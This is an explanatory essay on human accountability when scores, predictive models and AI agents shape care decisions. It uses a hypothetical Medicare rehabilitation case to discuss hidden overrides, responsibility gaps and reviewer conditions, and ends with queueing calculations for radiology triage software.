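# Human accountability for automated decisions in care, and models that override staff unseen

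## How automated components enter care decisions, and what it means to answer for one

Insurers, hospitals and public agencies use software to help decide who gets care, how much of it and how soon. Some of this software is just a points score on a form, some is a predictive model trained on past patients' records, and some newer systems are AI agents that collect documents and draft recommendations. An automated component is any score, rule set, predictive model or AI agent whose output feeds into a decision about a person's care. In many settings, a clinician, assessor or caseworker (the reviewer) must look at the output before the decision takes effect, and the decision goes out under the reviewer's name. How far the reviewer can answer for the decision depends on how much the component had already determined before the reviewer received the file.

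In this hypothetical case, a woman of 78 breaks her hip, has surgery and moves to the rehabilitation unit of a skilled nursing facility. Like more than half of people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, she gets her benefits through a private insurer, an arrangement called Medicare Advantage. On the day she arrives, a coordinator working for the insurer types in her age, diagnosis, living situation and mobility score. A model compares her with past patients and predicts a stay of 17 days, which the coordinator enters as the target. On day 14 the software prompts the coordinator to prepare her file for review. The coordinator sends a physician a one-page summary saying that the wound has healed and she walks forty metres with a frame. The summary omits a therapist's note, in her file, that she cannot yet climb the stairs to her flat. The physician,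 who has thirty files that afternoon, agrees that she no longer needs daily skilled care and signs. She receives a notice on day 15, and her coverage ends on day 17. Tools that predict length of stay do exist, and the best known, nH Predict, is now the subject of lawsuits.

On paper, the decision followed the rules. Federal regulation 42 CFR 422.566, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires a physician or other professional with suitable expertise to review an adverse medical necessity decision before the insurer issues it, and a physician did. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, lists what such a decision must be based on, including the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes, and all of that was in the file. But if the model had returned 24 days, nobody would have opened the file on day 14, the physician would have had nothing to sign, and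 the patient would have had another week of therapy, even though her hip and the stairs were no different.

### The care processes

Prior authorization is an insurer's requirement that it approve a treatment before paying for it. HealthCare.gov's glossary entry, *Preauthorization*, defines it as a decision by the insurer that a service, drug or piece of equipment is medically necessary, with the caveat that approval does not guarantee payment. The decision depends on a medical necessity review, in which someone compares the request with the coverage criteria and the patient's record and decides whether the patient needs the service. Insurers make the same judgment during a course of treatment, as in the example, and again when the bill arrives.

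In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers received 1.7 prior authorization requests per member and refused 7.7% of them in whole or in part, according to the US health policy research organisation KFF (*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, 2026). It is harder to establish how many of those requests pass through AI. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by the association of state insurance regulators in which 37% of large health insurers reported using AI for prior authorization, but notes that concrete evidence on how widely these tools are used and how well they work remains scarce.

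In home care, an assessor visits the person, asks whether they can wash, dress and cook, and records the answers on a standard form. A formula can then turn the answers into a level of need, and that level into weekly hours or a budget, as the Australian government's assessment tool does for older people.

Triage and waiting lists sort people by urgency when there are more people than places. Sometimes no one reviews the result. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes chatbots in Ghana that take a patient's symptoms by phone and return a risk class or a referral with no clinician in between. In hospital wards, software monitors heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results and alerts a nurse when a score crosses a threshold.

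### Five routes from output to outcome

A component in these processes can affect what happens to a patient in five ways. Software products vary in what they store, but they usually record less about a component's influence when it looks less like a decision.

An automated component enters a care decision most directly when its output determines whether a person gets further care. At a tuberculosis screening site, software scores a chest X-ray, and a person whose score falls below the threshold goes home without further tests. Brown and Yamoah discuss systems of this type in Tanzania, which are designed to run where no radiologist is present. Such a decision tends to leave a trace, since there is a result to file and a person to turn away, although that person may never learn that software read the X-ray.

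A component can also set a default or a target, as in the rehabilitation case. The coordinator was free to change the predicted date, day 17, but extending the stay would have required someone to act, and perhaps to justify acting. Routine alone was enough to end it on time. The prediction leaves only a partial record. The predicted date is in the insurer's system, while the patient has a notice whose required contents, in FindLaw's text of 42 CFR 422.624, are mostly dates and appeal rights: when coverage ends, when she starts to pay, and how to appeal. According to CMS's *FFS & MA NOMNC/DENC*, a guidance page from the federal agency that runs Medicare, she receives the specific reasons only if she asks for an expedited review. Those requirements don't include any mention of the predicted date.

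The effect of ordering a queue is even harder to notice. Suppose a hospital scores everyone waiting for a hip replacement, but the formula ignores pain at night, so one patient is 340th in line when she might have been 90th. No one refuses her anything, so there is no refusal for staff to sign or for her to appeal. The reason for her place is lost at the next recalculation unless the hospital stores each day's order and the scores behind it.

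Automated components usually enter bedside decisions through a protocol. For example, when a patient's score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, crosses a threshold, hospital policy requires the nurse to draw blood and call a doctor within the hour. The system records the time of the alert. If the score stays just under the threshold, there is no alert, and if treatment starts late as a result, the patient's record shows nothing unusual.

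An option that never appeared on the screen is the hardest to find afterwards. Suppose a discharge planner opens a menu of services for a stroke patient and sees only home visits and a nursing facility, because a rule has filtered out inpatient rehabilitation. The planner picks the nursing facility, and the record names the planner as having chosen it, with no sign that rehabilitation was left out. Mello and colleagues worry about a milder form of this in insurance, where an AI tool assembles the evidence and writes the summary that the medical reviewer reads, and so may influence what the reviewer thinks is the right answer. They don't measure this effect, but they are concerned enough to propose that a professional assess complex requests without any AI-curated summary. They also report that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell providers when they have used AI, so outsiders would have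 trouble checking.

None of the five routes needs machine learning. If a printed table of average stays by age and diagnosis replaced the model in the rehabilitation case, the result could still be day 17, with the same summary and the same signature under it. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to classifying systems in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of 28 reports. Software could count as adapting its next step to new information even if it followed fixed rules and learned nothing. Mello and colleagues likewise point to evidence of many erroneous denials by human reviewers and by algorithms without AI.

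A person can later read a rule set and work through a case by hand, if its owner lets them see it. It is much harder to tell why a predictive model produced a given output, and a model trained on an insurer's past decisions can learn from old denials as if they had all been correct. This difference affects how well anyone can explain a decision, but either kind of system can take the decision away from the reviewer.

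### Hidden override and staff override

A hidden override occurs when an automated component settles the outcome, or nearly so, while the record names a human as the one who decided. The Ghanaian chatbot may settle a good deal, but it doesn't fit this definition because no clinician is named on the result, so anyone who looks can see that a reviewer is missing. The rehabilitation case differs because a person is named.

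Researchers already disagree about whether a clinician's name on a decision is enough to establish accountability. Brown and Yamoah hold that a clinician who reviews and endorses an output remains accountable for it. El Arab and colleagues argue more cautiously that a signature documents a checkpoint, and that effective control also depends on whether the reviewer had adequate information, time, competence and independence, and could in practice stop the process. The second view fits the example better, because a physician with thirty files and a one-page summary has the formal power to say no but little information on which to base a refusal.

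Agreement with the component is not by itself a hidden override. If the physician had read the therapist's note, telephoned the unit and still concluded that the patient could go home on the model's date, the decision would have been the physician's own. The test is whether a different output would have led to a different outcome for the same patient with the same file. This cannot be determined from one signed decision, so measuring a component's influence requires comparisons across many cases. The term does not imply that anyone meant to hide anything, or that day 17 was the wrong day.

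A staff override occurs when a member of staff decides to depart from the component's recommendation. If the physician had extended coverage to day 24 against the target, that would have been an override. Anyone with access to both the recommendations and the decisions can count overrides, because the two differ in each case.

### Denied care and delayed care

Denied care is care that an insurer, hospital or agency refuses, wholly or in part. KFF gives the example of a partial denial in which an insurer approves 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions. Delayed care arrives later than it otherwise would have. Under the Medicare Advantage rule on FindLaw, an insurer makes a determination when it refuses care, ends an authorized course of treatment prematurely, or fails to approve care in time when the delay would harm the patient's health. A delay can therefore be a legal decision even if nobody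 recorded it as one.

A denial that the insurer later reverses still delays care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises two reports by the inspector general of the US health department, which found that an initial denial delayed the requested care by 5 to 6 days on average. Slow answers seem to matter less for the typical request. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a median response time of about one day for standard requests, though some may have taken much longer.

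An insurer's denial stands unless someone appeals it. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that in June 2024, patients and their providers appealed 18% of denied admissions to skilled nursing facilities, and insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed. The inspector general concludes that insurers had at first denied some people care they needed, which is fair for the appealed cases. The conclusion cannot be assumed to hold equally for the other 82%, since people with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal. KFF adds that an insurer may prefer to reverse a denial rather than let an outside reviewer overrule it and lower its quality rating. The figures also do not separate requests that involved a model from the rest.

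### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to face consequences for it. This definition follows Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If there is no possibility of consequences, the actor is only supplying information. Openness alone is not enough either, because publishing a model's error rate does not oblige anyone to defend what happened to a particular patient. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a good quality in an official or organisation. The physician in the example may be conscientious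 and still never have to explain the signature to anyone.

Bovens wrote about European public bodies, but the scheme also fits a private insurer. If the patient appeals, an independent review body becomes the forum. A court or a medical board could also be a forum, with the court examining legality and the board examining the physician's professional standards. A model cannot be the actor because, although it may produce an explanation of sorts, no forum can oblige it to justify itself, and it has nothing to lose from the verdict.

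The forum then faces what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Someone built the model, a manager made its prediction a target, a coordinator wrote the summary and a physician signed. The forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or start with its head and pass blame down the chain of command. It can also pick any member to answer for all, or judge each person by what he or she contributed. Bovens considers this last approach morally far more adequate, and medical tribunals work that way. But if the override was hidden, the physician contributed little and so answers for little, and the forum has to look for others responsible among people the record does not name. Holding the insurer to account avoids that search but does not settle who should have acted differently.

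Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame, which on most accounts depends on what that person knew and could control. It does not require a forum, so the manager who turned a prediction into a target may deserve blame even if nobody ever asks about it.

Liability is legal responsibility to pay or be punished for harm, and it may fall on someone who had little control. The rule on ending coverage is a small example. The nursing facility must deliver the notice, but if the delivery is invalid, the insurer must pay for continued care until two days after the patient receives a valid notice, according to the text in FindLaw. Nobody has to show that the insurer was at fault.

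The International Council of Nurses' professional code also holds nurses personally accountable for ethical practice, but El Arab and colleagues stress that such guidance does not determine legal liability. They found that none of the 28 reports they reviewed evaluated accountability or redress after an AI-related error. They raise the concern that nurses could end up answering for outputs they lack the information or authority to control, but say that no one has demonstrated this outcome.

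## Arguments about whether staff can answer for an outcome a model has shaped

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), a paper about machines that learn, links blame to knowledge and control through three conditions. A person must know the facts surrounding the action, be able to decide freely whether to act, and have suitable alternatives to choose from. Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) applies a similar test to officials in large organisations. Their act or omission must be a cause of the outcome, and they must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

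### The physician's signature against the three conditions

The physician who ended the rehabilitation patient's coverage did not know that she couldn't climb her stairs. The therapist's note was in the file, however, and Thompson excuses ignorance only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. The physician had thirty files to review in a four-hour afternoon, or eight minutes for each, and a tidy one-page summary gave little reason to look further, so the ignorance looks mostly excusable. It would look less excusable if the physician had already noticed that several summaries left out therapists' notes.

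Control is harder to judge. Coverage would have continued if the physician had refused to sign, so the signature was a cause of the outcome. The prediction was also a cause, since a forecast of 24 days would have kept the file closed, but the model's influence does not cancel the physician's. The physician is not excused because a colleague would have signed anyway. As Thompson points out, that excuse would clear each person in turn and leave nobody responsible. The physician did, however, have no say over which files came up, on which day, or what the summary contained. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which a person keeps the final decision while software redistributes the attention and confidence that go into it.

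The physician could in principle have extended coverage, telephoned the unit or sent the file back for a fuller summary. Thompson compares officials who plead that they had no choice with Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still chooses, and others can judge the choice as long as they say which options were realistically available. Sending files back was barely a realistic option if it would have put the physician behind quota and at risk of losing the contract.

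The physician is therefore accountable, but for less than the record suggests. Thompson recommends describing outcomes narrowly when many people contributed to them. It would be unfair to hold the physician responsible for the whole lost week of therapy, but fair to ask why they signed a medical judgement after reading only a summary.

### Gaps and many hands

Matthias thinks that with some machines nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Ordinarily the operator answers for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer answers for one that does not. The manual marks the boundary because it describes what the machine will do. A machine that keeps learning in use has no such manual. In one of his examples, a lift system adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, the operator could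 not have prevented it, and society will not give up such machines. He concludes that it would be unjust to blame anybody, since nobody had enough control, and he calls the result the responsibility gap.

In a footnote, he considers the obvious remedy of having an expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, using the example of software that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. But the developers meant the software for places without experts, and nobody would need it if there were an expert at every machine. The same problem comes up wherever software is supposed to save staff time. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) describes Dora, an automated telephone agent that British hospitals use for routine calls such as follow-up after cataract surgery. In one review, 742 patients completed a call and 445 of them needed no clinician appointment.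 If a clinician had to repeat each call before signing for it, most of that saving would disappear. Reading the agent's report is quicker, but then the clinician depends on what the agent recorded.

For the rehabilitation patient, the argument holds only in part. Perhaps nobody could have explained in advance why the model would predict 17 days for her, but it was easy to foresee that the prediction would be too short for some patients. Matthias rejects this kind of statistical knowledge because good average performance does not rule out a particular error. Thompson's standard for executives seems better here. They need not have foreseen a subordinate's specific mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. The manager who turned the prediction into a target is responsible by that standard.

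The gap also has little to do with formulas and points scores, which people can read and correct, although hidden overrides occur with those too. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, therefore do not limit the accountability problem to opaque models or full automation. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a book chapter, argues that autonomous systems need not produce a gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

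In most care decisions, the difficulty is instead the problem of many hands, which Thompson named in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied it to computing in the 1990s and identified three other barriers to accountability: bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and firms' ownership of software without liability for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* counts her among the writers who shifted the discussion from who must pay for harm to who must answer for it.

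Thompson holds that investigators can pursue individuals much further than they usually do, though he admits a limit. In the rehabilitation case, each person's fault was small, but the harm repeated over thousands of patients is far greater than the sum of those faults, and no division of blame will account for all of it.

### Where the blame lands

People still assign blame, often to whoever was closest to the failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the nearest human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She argues that the operator can take the blame and so protect the technology's reputation. Her main case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it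 from a tank that stayed full, concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogged equipment that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running.

Elish holds the operators partly responsible, since their actions did make the accident worse, but argues that they received a disproportionate share of the blame. Her argument also applies to a physician working from a summary that someone else wrote. It applies less well in another respect, because her cases are public disasters with official inquiries, whereas sending a patient home a week early seldom prompts one. It may be that no one is blamed, and the practical effect of the signature is to make the decision look finished.

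Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) make the legal argument in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*. Suppose software recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The clinician can accept or replace the advice, but may not know that the software is less accurate for some ethnic groups. If the patient comes to harm, suing the software company in England is very expensive because the patient must prove a defect in an opaque product. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence, and the hospital, as employer, will be able to pay. Such a claim succeeds only if the court finds the clinician at fault, so the clinician absorbs liability as a heat sink absorbs heat. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues base this forecast on how English law works and do not count the clinicians whom patients have sued.

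*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* gives two answers to the objection that it doesn't matter who is held liable as long as the patient is compensated. A lawsuit damages a clinician professionally and personally even when the employer pays, and a company that never pays has little reason to make its product better than profit requires. The second answer is stronger because it concerns future patients as well as clinicians.

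The threat of liability also changes how reviewers behave. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan that an AI tool has flagged as probable cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy, but rejecting it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and being liable if the tool turns out to be right. Agreeing with the tool is therefore easier, whatever the endocrinologist believes.

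Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, criticises the rules that give people this role. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automation, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. He objects first that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, partly because of automation bias. He then argues that requiring oversight that does not work makes a poor tool look safe and shifts accountability from the leaders who adopted the tool to the staff who operate it. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when criticised, described it as only a second opinion for staff to review. An insurer that has a physician sign every file can defend itself in the same two ways.

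The second objection is hard to rebut, since it holds even where a reviewer sometimes catches mistakes. The first is easier to dispute, because much of Green's evidence comes from criminal justice and laboratory tasks, and he cites one child welfare tool, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose errors staff were often able to override. He also accepts that some designs help, such as asking people for a preliminary judgement before they see the output. He opposes letting algorithms decide alone, and would require agencies to justify each tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval before using it.

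### Control by way of reasons

The main philosophical reply began in debates about weapons. Some militaries considered it enough to have an operator somewhere in the chain of decisions, but critics found that too loose. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, such operators tend to have limited knowledge and little time, and the way a system presents information can bias them. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) therefore proposed tracking and tracing as the two conditions that control must meet for responsibility to follow from it.

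*Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study with physicians, quotes a definition of tracking under which the system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". To test for this, one decides whose reasons count and which ones, changes a single reason while holding everything else fixed, and sees whether the outcome changes. For Medicare coverage, the reasons that count are the patient's medical needs. If the therapist had written that the patient climbed the stairs without trouble, her coverage would still have ended on day 17, as it did when she could not climb them. The system as a whole, including the physician, was therefore not tracking her medical needs.

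The software was still tracking something, however, since it prompted the coordinator on day 14, as the insurer had set it to do. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes near-term instructions from the more distant purpose behind them, and notes that a system can follow the instructions impeccably while failing the purpose. It also relays an argument that the reasons a system tracks must be good ones, not just whatever moves the person in charge. On that argument, a manager who cared only about cost would not gain meaningful control by buying software that tracked cost.

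Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. In the example, the developer knows how often the prediction is wrong but may not know that the insurer uses it as an end date. The manager knows about the end date but may never have asked for the error rate. The physician knows neither. Tracing fails until one person knows both the error rate and how the prediction is used, and the easiest fix is probably to show the manager the error rate.

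These conditions are useful for locating the fault, and they apply to both rule sets and predictive models. They are weaker as a defence of staff responsibility. *An absurdist ethics of AI* reports that later work extends the "system" to the whole pipeline from developer to government user, and one well-informed person anywhere in that pipeline can satisfy tracing. The insurer could meet the condition by having a competent manager, even if the physician understood nothing about the model. A human would still be responsible in that case, but the record would name the wrong person.

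### Responsibility by role, and by choice of tool

Another reply is that people can be responsible without controlling each output, because they take on responsibility when they accept a role, and institutions can assign it in advance. Matthias himself says that an operator who starts an ordinary machine signals that they accept responsibility for what it does. A physician who takes a job reviewing coverage decisions might be doing the same.

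Role responsibility works reasonably well for the duty to explain, because the patient knows whom to ask, but it fails if that person has nothing useful to say. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a public employee who ranks job applicants with rating software. Her managers press her to use it, she has little time, and nobody told her in training that the software is unsuitable for the post. She gives her reasons truthfully when asked, but no reasonable questioner should find them satisfactory. Punishing her would not produce accountability either. Role responsibility can also be too weak at the top of an organisation. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observes that political leaders who "take responsibility" for a failure typically suffer few consequences, and that the search for anyone else responsible often stops there.

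Thompson's own proposal assigns responsibility for the design of the process. The organisation names an overseer now, who watches for faults and changes the process or recommends changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if the faults persist. The overseer has to be both independent and knowledgeable, and Thompson concedes that these requirements conflict, since the people who know an organisation best usually depend on it.

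Green argues that responsibility belongs to whoever chose and configured the tool, citing a wrongful arrest in Detroit where police had relied on a false facial recognition match. The vendors blamed the operators, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, add that in hospitals nobody may have clearly taken responsibility for justifying the important choices in public. They call such a choice, whether of purpose, threshold, population or priority, an "unclaimed decision". For instance, software that reorders a referral queue contains a definition of urgency, and evidence that the software classifies accurately does not justify that definition. In their framework,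 the deploying institution stays accountable even where it delegates powers to patients' representatives.

The view is right about settings, because the manager could have found out how often patients needed more than the predicted stay and could have changed the target for everyone at once. It doesn't hold for facts about an individual patient, because the manager never saw the therapist's note. If the physician had read the note and signed anyway, the manager's choice of target would not excuse the physician. This is a reason to divide responsibility, and *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) mentions an American Medical Association proposal to share it among developers, the hospital that uses the AI and the clinician. Sharing responsibility brings back the problem of many hands unless someone writes down who answers for which part.

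### The case for and against staff overrides

Reviewers who depart from the model may protect patients, but there is also a serious case against such departures, based partly on fairness. Two patients with the same hip problem and the same stairs at home should get the same number of days of coverage. If one physician extends coverage readily and another almost never does, the number depends on which physician reviews the case. Green describes this as a lasting dilemma for public officials, who must treat everyone alike by following rules but also respond to individual circumstances. Defenders of uniform rules, including the Australian department responsible for home-care assessment, emphasize the duty to treat everyone alike.

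Green accepts evidence that algorithms can make policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. He also reports that in several US jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants and detained them, and that judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

In a hypothetical set of 100 files, a model is wrong in 20. A physician overrides it in 15 files, each time to extend care that the model would have ended, and is right in 6 of them. This corrects 6 errors and introduces 9, raising the total from 20 to 23. Overrides lower the error count only if more than half are right. But the 9 new errors keep patients in care longer than necessary, while the 6 corrected errors would have sent patients home too soon. If ending care wrongly is more than one and a half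 times as bad as extending it wrongly, the overrides did more good than harm despite the higher error count.

Even excellent predictions of how long similar patients stayed in the past do not establish whether this patient still needs skilled care, which is what the physician must decide. An override is best justified when the reviewer has a relevant fact that the component lacked, such as the stairs, and least justified when the reviewer only weighs the same facts differently, since that is where consistency matters most and human judgement has the poorer record. Green would object that people do not reliably combine an algorithm's advice with other considerations, and that an agency should add the missing fact to the algorithm or stop using the algorithm. That is sound advice for the next version of the software, but it comes too late for this patient, whose coverage ends on day 17.

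### What a signature needs

A reviewer's signature carries real responsibility only if the reviewer has information, time, competence, authority and protection from reprisal, much as El Arab and colleagues require for effective control. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a work on operating AI systems that write software, lists similar conditions. It says that when a person lacked the authority to halt an action, access to the relevant facts, the tools to change it or time to intervene, they were held responsible because they were close to the action, not because they controlled it.

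Green reports that officials often already have the power to override and use it badly, that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that training does not eliminate automation bias. These findings bear on whether review improves decisions. They do not undermine the five conditions, which concern whether it is fair to hold the reviewer responsible. A reviewer who meets all five can still make a mistake, and is then properly responsible for it.

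Information means the patient's file, including whatever the summary left out, and some idea of how the component performs on similar patients. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* describes Decision2Care, a system that records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it assigned to each option, so that a clinician can approve, modify or reject a proposed order. Its evaluation was retrospective, so it did not show how clinicians would use the record. Lawton and colleagues suggest a different design, in which the software predicts the results of each treatment but recommends none, and the clinician and patient decide together.

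Time is easier to check. If a typical file takes twenty minutes to read and the schedule allows eight, the reviewer is signing for something he or she could not have read in full. A competent reviewer must understand both the clinical field and the tool's limits, and Loi and Spielkamp's employee did not understand the tool's limits. The reviewer must also have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect, and changing it must be no harder than agreeing. Some agencies require written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. That may discourage careless overrides, but if agreeing takes only a click, the procedure favours the tool's output.

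Protection from reprisal is the condition most likely to go unmet without anyone noticing, because a reviewer who fears losing a contract may stop disagreeing. The reprisal can be a poor performance rating or, as with the endocrinologist, exposure to a lawsuit that the reviewer would have avoided by agreeing. One way to check is to find out what happened to the last reviewer who often departed from the target.

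When a condition is missing, the reviewer is less responsible for the outcome, and whoever withheld the condition bears the rest of the responsibility. A manager who schedules thirty files for an afternoon is responsible for what the physician had no time to read. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends moving responsibility to the role that already holds the controls, and warns that leaving the label of responsibility where it is "preserves the gap by design".

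## Calculating how much a model delays care and how much it sways reviewers

A hospital or insurer can check some of these conditions with simple arithmetic. The calculations below estimate how long a reordered queue keeps patients waiting, how much a model's output changes reviewers' decisions, and how many files reviewers have time to read. The numbers are illustrative, except those from named studies.

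### Delay from reordering a queue

One radiologist reads scans for a hospital. Patients arrive at random, five an hour on average, and a scan takes ten minutes on average. Software flags 20% of the scans as suspicious. The radiologist reads flagged scans first, but always finishes the scan already on the screen. Cobham (1954), in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems*, derived the average waits for queues of this kind:

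W1 = W0 / (1 − r1)

W2 = W0 / ((1 − r1)(1 − r1 − r2))

W1 is the average wait for flagged patients, and W2 is the average wait for everyone else. The two groups take up shares r1 and r2 of the radiologist's time. Flagged scans take 10 minutes of every hour, so r1 is 1/6, and the other scans take 40 minutes, so r2 is 2/3. W0 is the average time a new arrival waits for the radiologist to finish the scan in progress. The radiologist is busy 5/6 of the time. If reading times follow an exponential distribution, as is usually assumed, a scan in progress needs another 10 minutes on average, however long it has already taken. W0 is therefore 5/6 of 10 minutes, or about 8.3 minutes.

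In the lecture notes *Priority queues*, Virtamo derives both formulas by adding up what a patient waits for. A flagged patient waits for the scan in progress and for the flagged scans already in the queue. By Little's law, the average number of flagged scans in the queue equals their arrival rate multiplied by their average wait, so reading them takes r1 × W1. This gives W1 = W0 + r1W1, which rearranges to the first formula. An unflagged patient waits for the scan in progress, for all the scans already in the queue, and for any flagged patients who arrive later and go ahead. This gives W2 = W0 + r1W1 + r2W2 + r1W2, which rearranges to the second formula.

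With these numbers, flagged patients wait 10 minutes and the rest wait 60. If the radiologist read scans in order of arrival, everyone would wait 50 minutes on average. The software leaves the overall average unchanged because it changes the order of the work but not the amount. For each flagged patient who waits 40 minutes less, four unflagged patients each wait 10 minutes more. If every scan took exactly ten minutes, all three waits would be half as long. *The M/G/1 priority system*, another set of lecture notes, states the general law that when the order does not depend on how long each job takes, a shorter wait for one class always means a longer wait for another.

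| Arrivals per hour | Share flagged | Flagged patients wait | Others wait | Wait in order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 6 min | 11 min | 10 min |
| 5 | 20% | 10 min | 60 min | 50 min |
| 5 | 40% | 12.5 min | 75 min | 50 min |
| 5.5 | 20% | 11 min | 135 min | 110 min |

When arrivals rise from 5 to 5.5 an hour, flagged patients wait about a minute longer and the others wait 75 minutes longer. Above six an hour, the radiologist cannot keep up and the second formula no longer applies. Cobham acknowledged this limit in *Priority Assignment—A Correction* (1955). The radiologist would still see flagged patients quickly, while the queue of other patients grew without end. A manager who watches only the flagged patients' waits could therefore miss a serious staff shortage.

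Suppose the software missed a brain bleed in one of the unflagged patients. Although nobody decided that she should wait, she waits 60 minutes on average, which is 10 more than without the software and 50 more than if it had caught the bleed.

Average waits can hide the patients the software misses. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, calculate the average wait for patients who have the disease by weighting the waits of those the software catches and those it misses by each group's share. If the software catches nine in ten, who wait 10 minutes, and misses one in ten, who wait 60, the average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60, or 15 minutes. A hospital could truthfully report that urgent patients' average wait had fallen from 50 minutes to 15, although one in ten of them now waits longer than before.

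### What studies of radiology queues found

Most of the published work on these queues comes from staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears triage software for sale. In a 2023 paper, they estimated that the software saves diseased patients about 2 minutes when a lone radiologist is busy 30% of the time, and about an hour when the radiologist is busy 80% of the time. The second figure looks too high. If each scan takes ten minutes and the radiologist is busy 80% of the time, patients seen in order of arrival wait only 40 minutes on average, and reordering can't save more than that. But the formulas support the broader finding that triage software helps most where staff are short.

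Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied software at a Chicago hospital that flags possible blood clots in the lung. During working hours, the average time from scan to report for patients who had a clot fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes. At nights and weekends it fell by less than 3 minutes, which could have been chance. Their queueing model predicted the same pattern, with savings of 29.6 and 2.1 minutes. It also predicted that the software would save almost no time if a fourth radiologist worked during working hours, so the benefit depends on someone's staffing decision. The study compared periods before and after the software arrived, so other changes may have contributed. The researchers also excluded about a third of the scans because their recorded times were impossible, and they did not report how waits changed for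 patients without clots.

*A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to patients whose condition the software is not designed to find. It simulates a queue with three kinds of stroke, ranked for illustration with a blocked large artery as most urgent, a subarachnoid bleed second and a subdural bleed third. The simulated hospital had software only for the first and third. Patients with subarachnoid bleeds waited significantly longer than they would have with no software, and less urgent patients went ahead of them. When the hospital made the subdural software more sensitive, its false alarms accidentally moved some patients with subarachnoid bleeds up the queue. Nobody has yet confirmed these results in a working clinic, but they show how buying a tool for one disease can change how soon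 patients with another are seen, even if the buyer never considered that disease.

The longest wait can also rise while the average falls. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated a Hamburg hospital's X-ray queue using its own arrival and reporting times. For patients with a collapsed lung, prioritisation cut the average time to a report from 80 minutes to 36. The longest time rose from 890 minutes to 1,178, because the software missed some cases and sent them to the back. Setting it to miss fewer cases raised the longest time further, to 1,293 minutes. Based on the formulas, this may be because software that misses less usually flags more, so anyone it still misses has more people ahead. Adding a rule that moved any X-ray to the front after a maximum wait reduced the longest time to 979 minutes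 and raised the average by only 3 minutes. A hospital that installs the software without such a rule can be asked to justify that choice.

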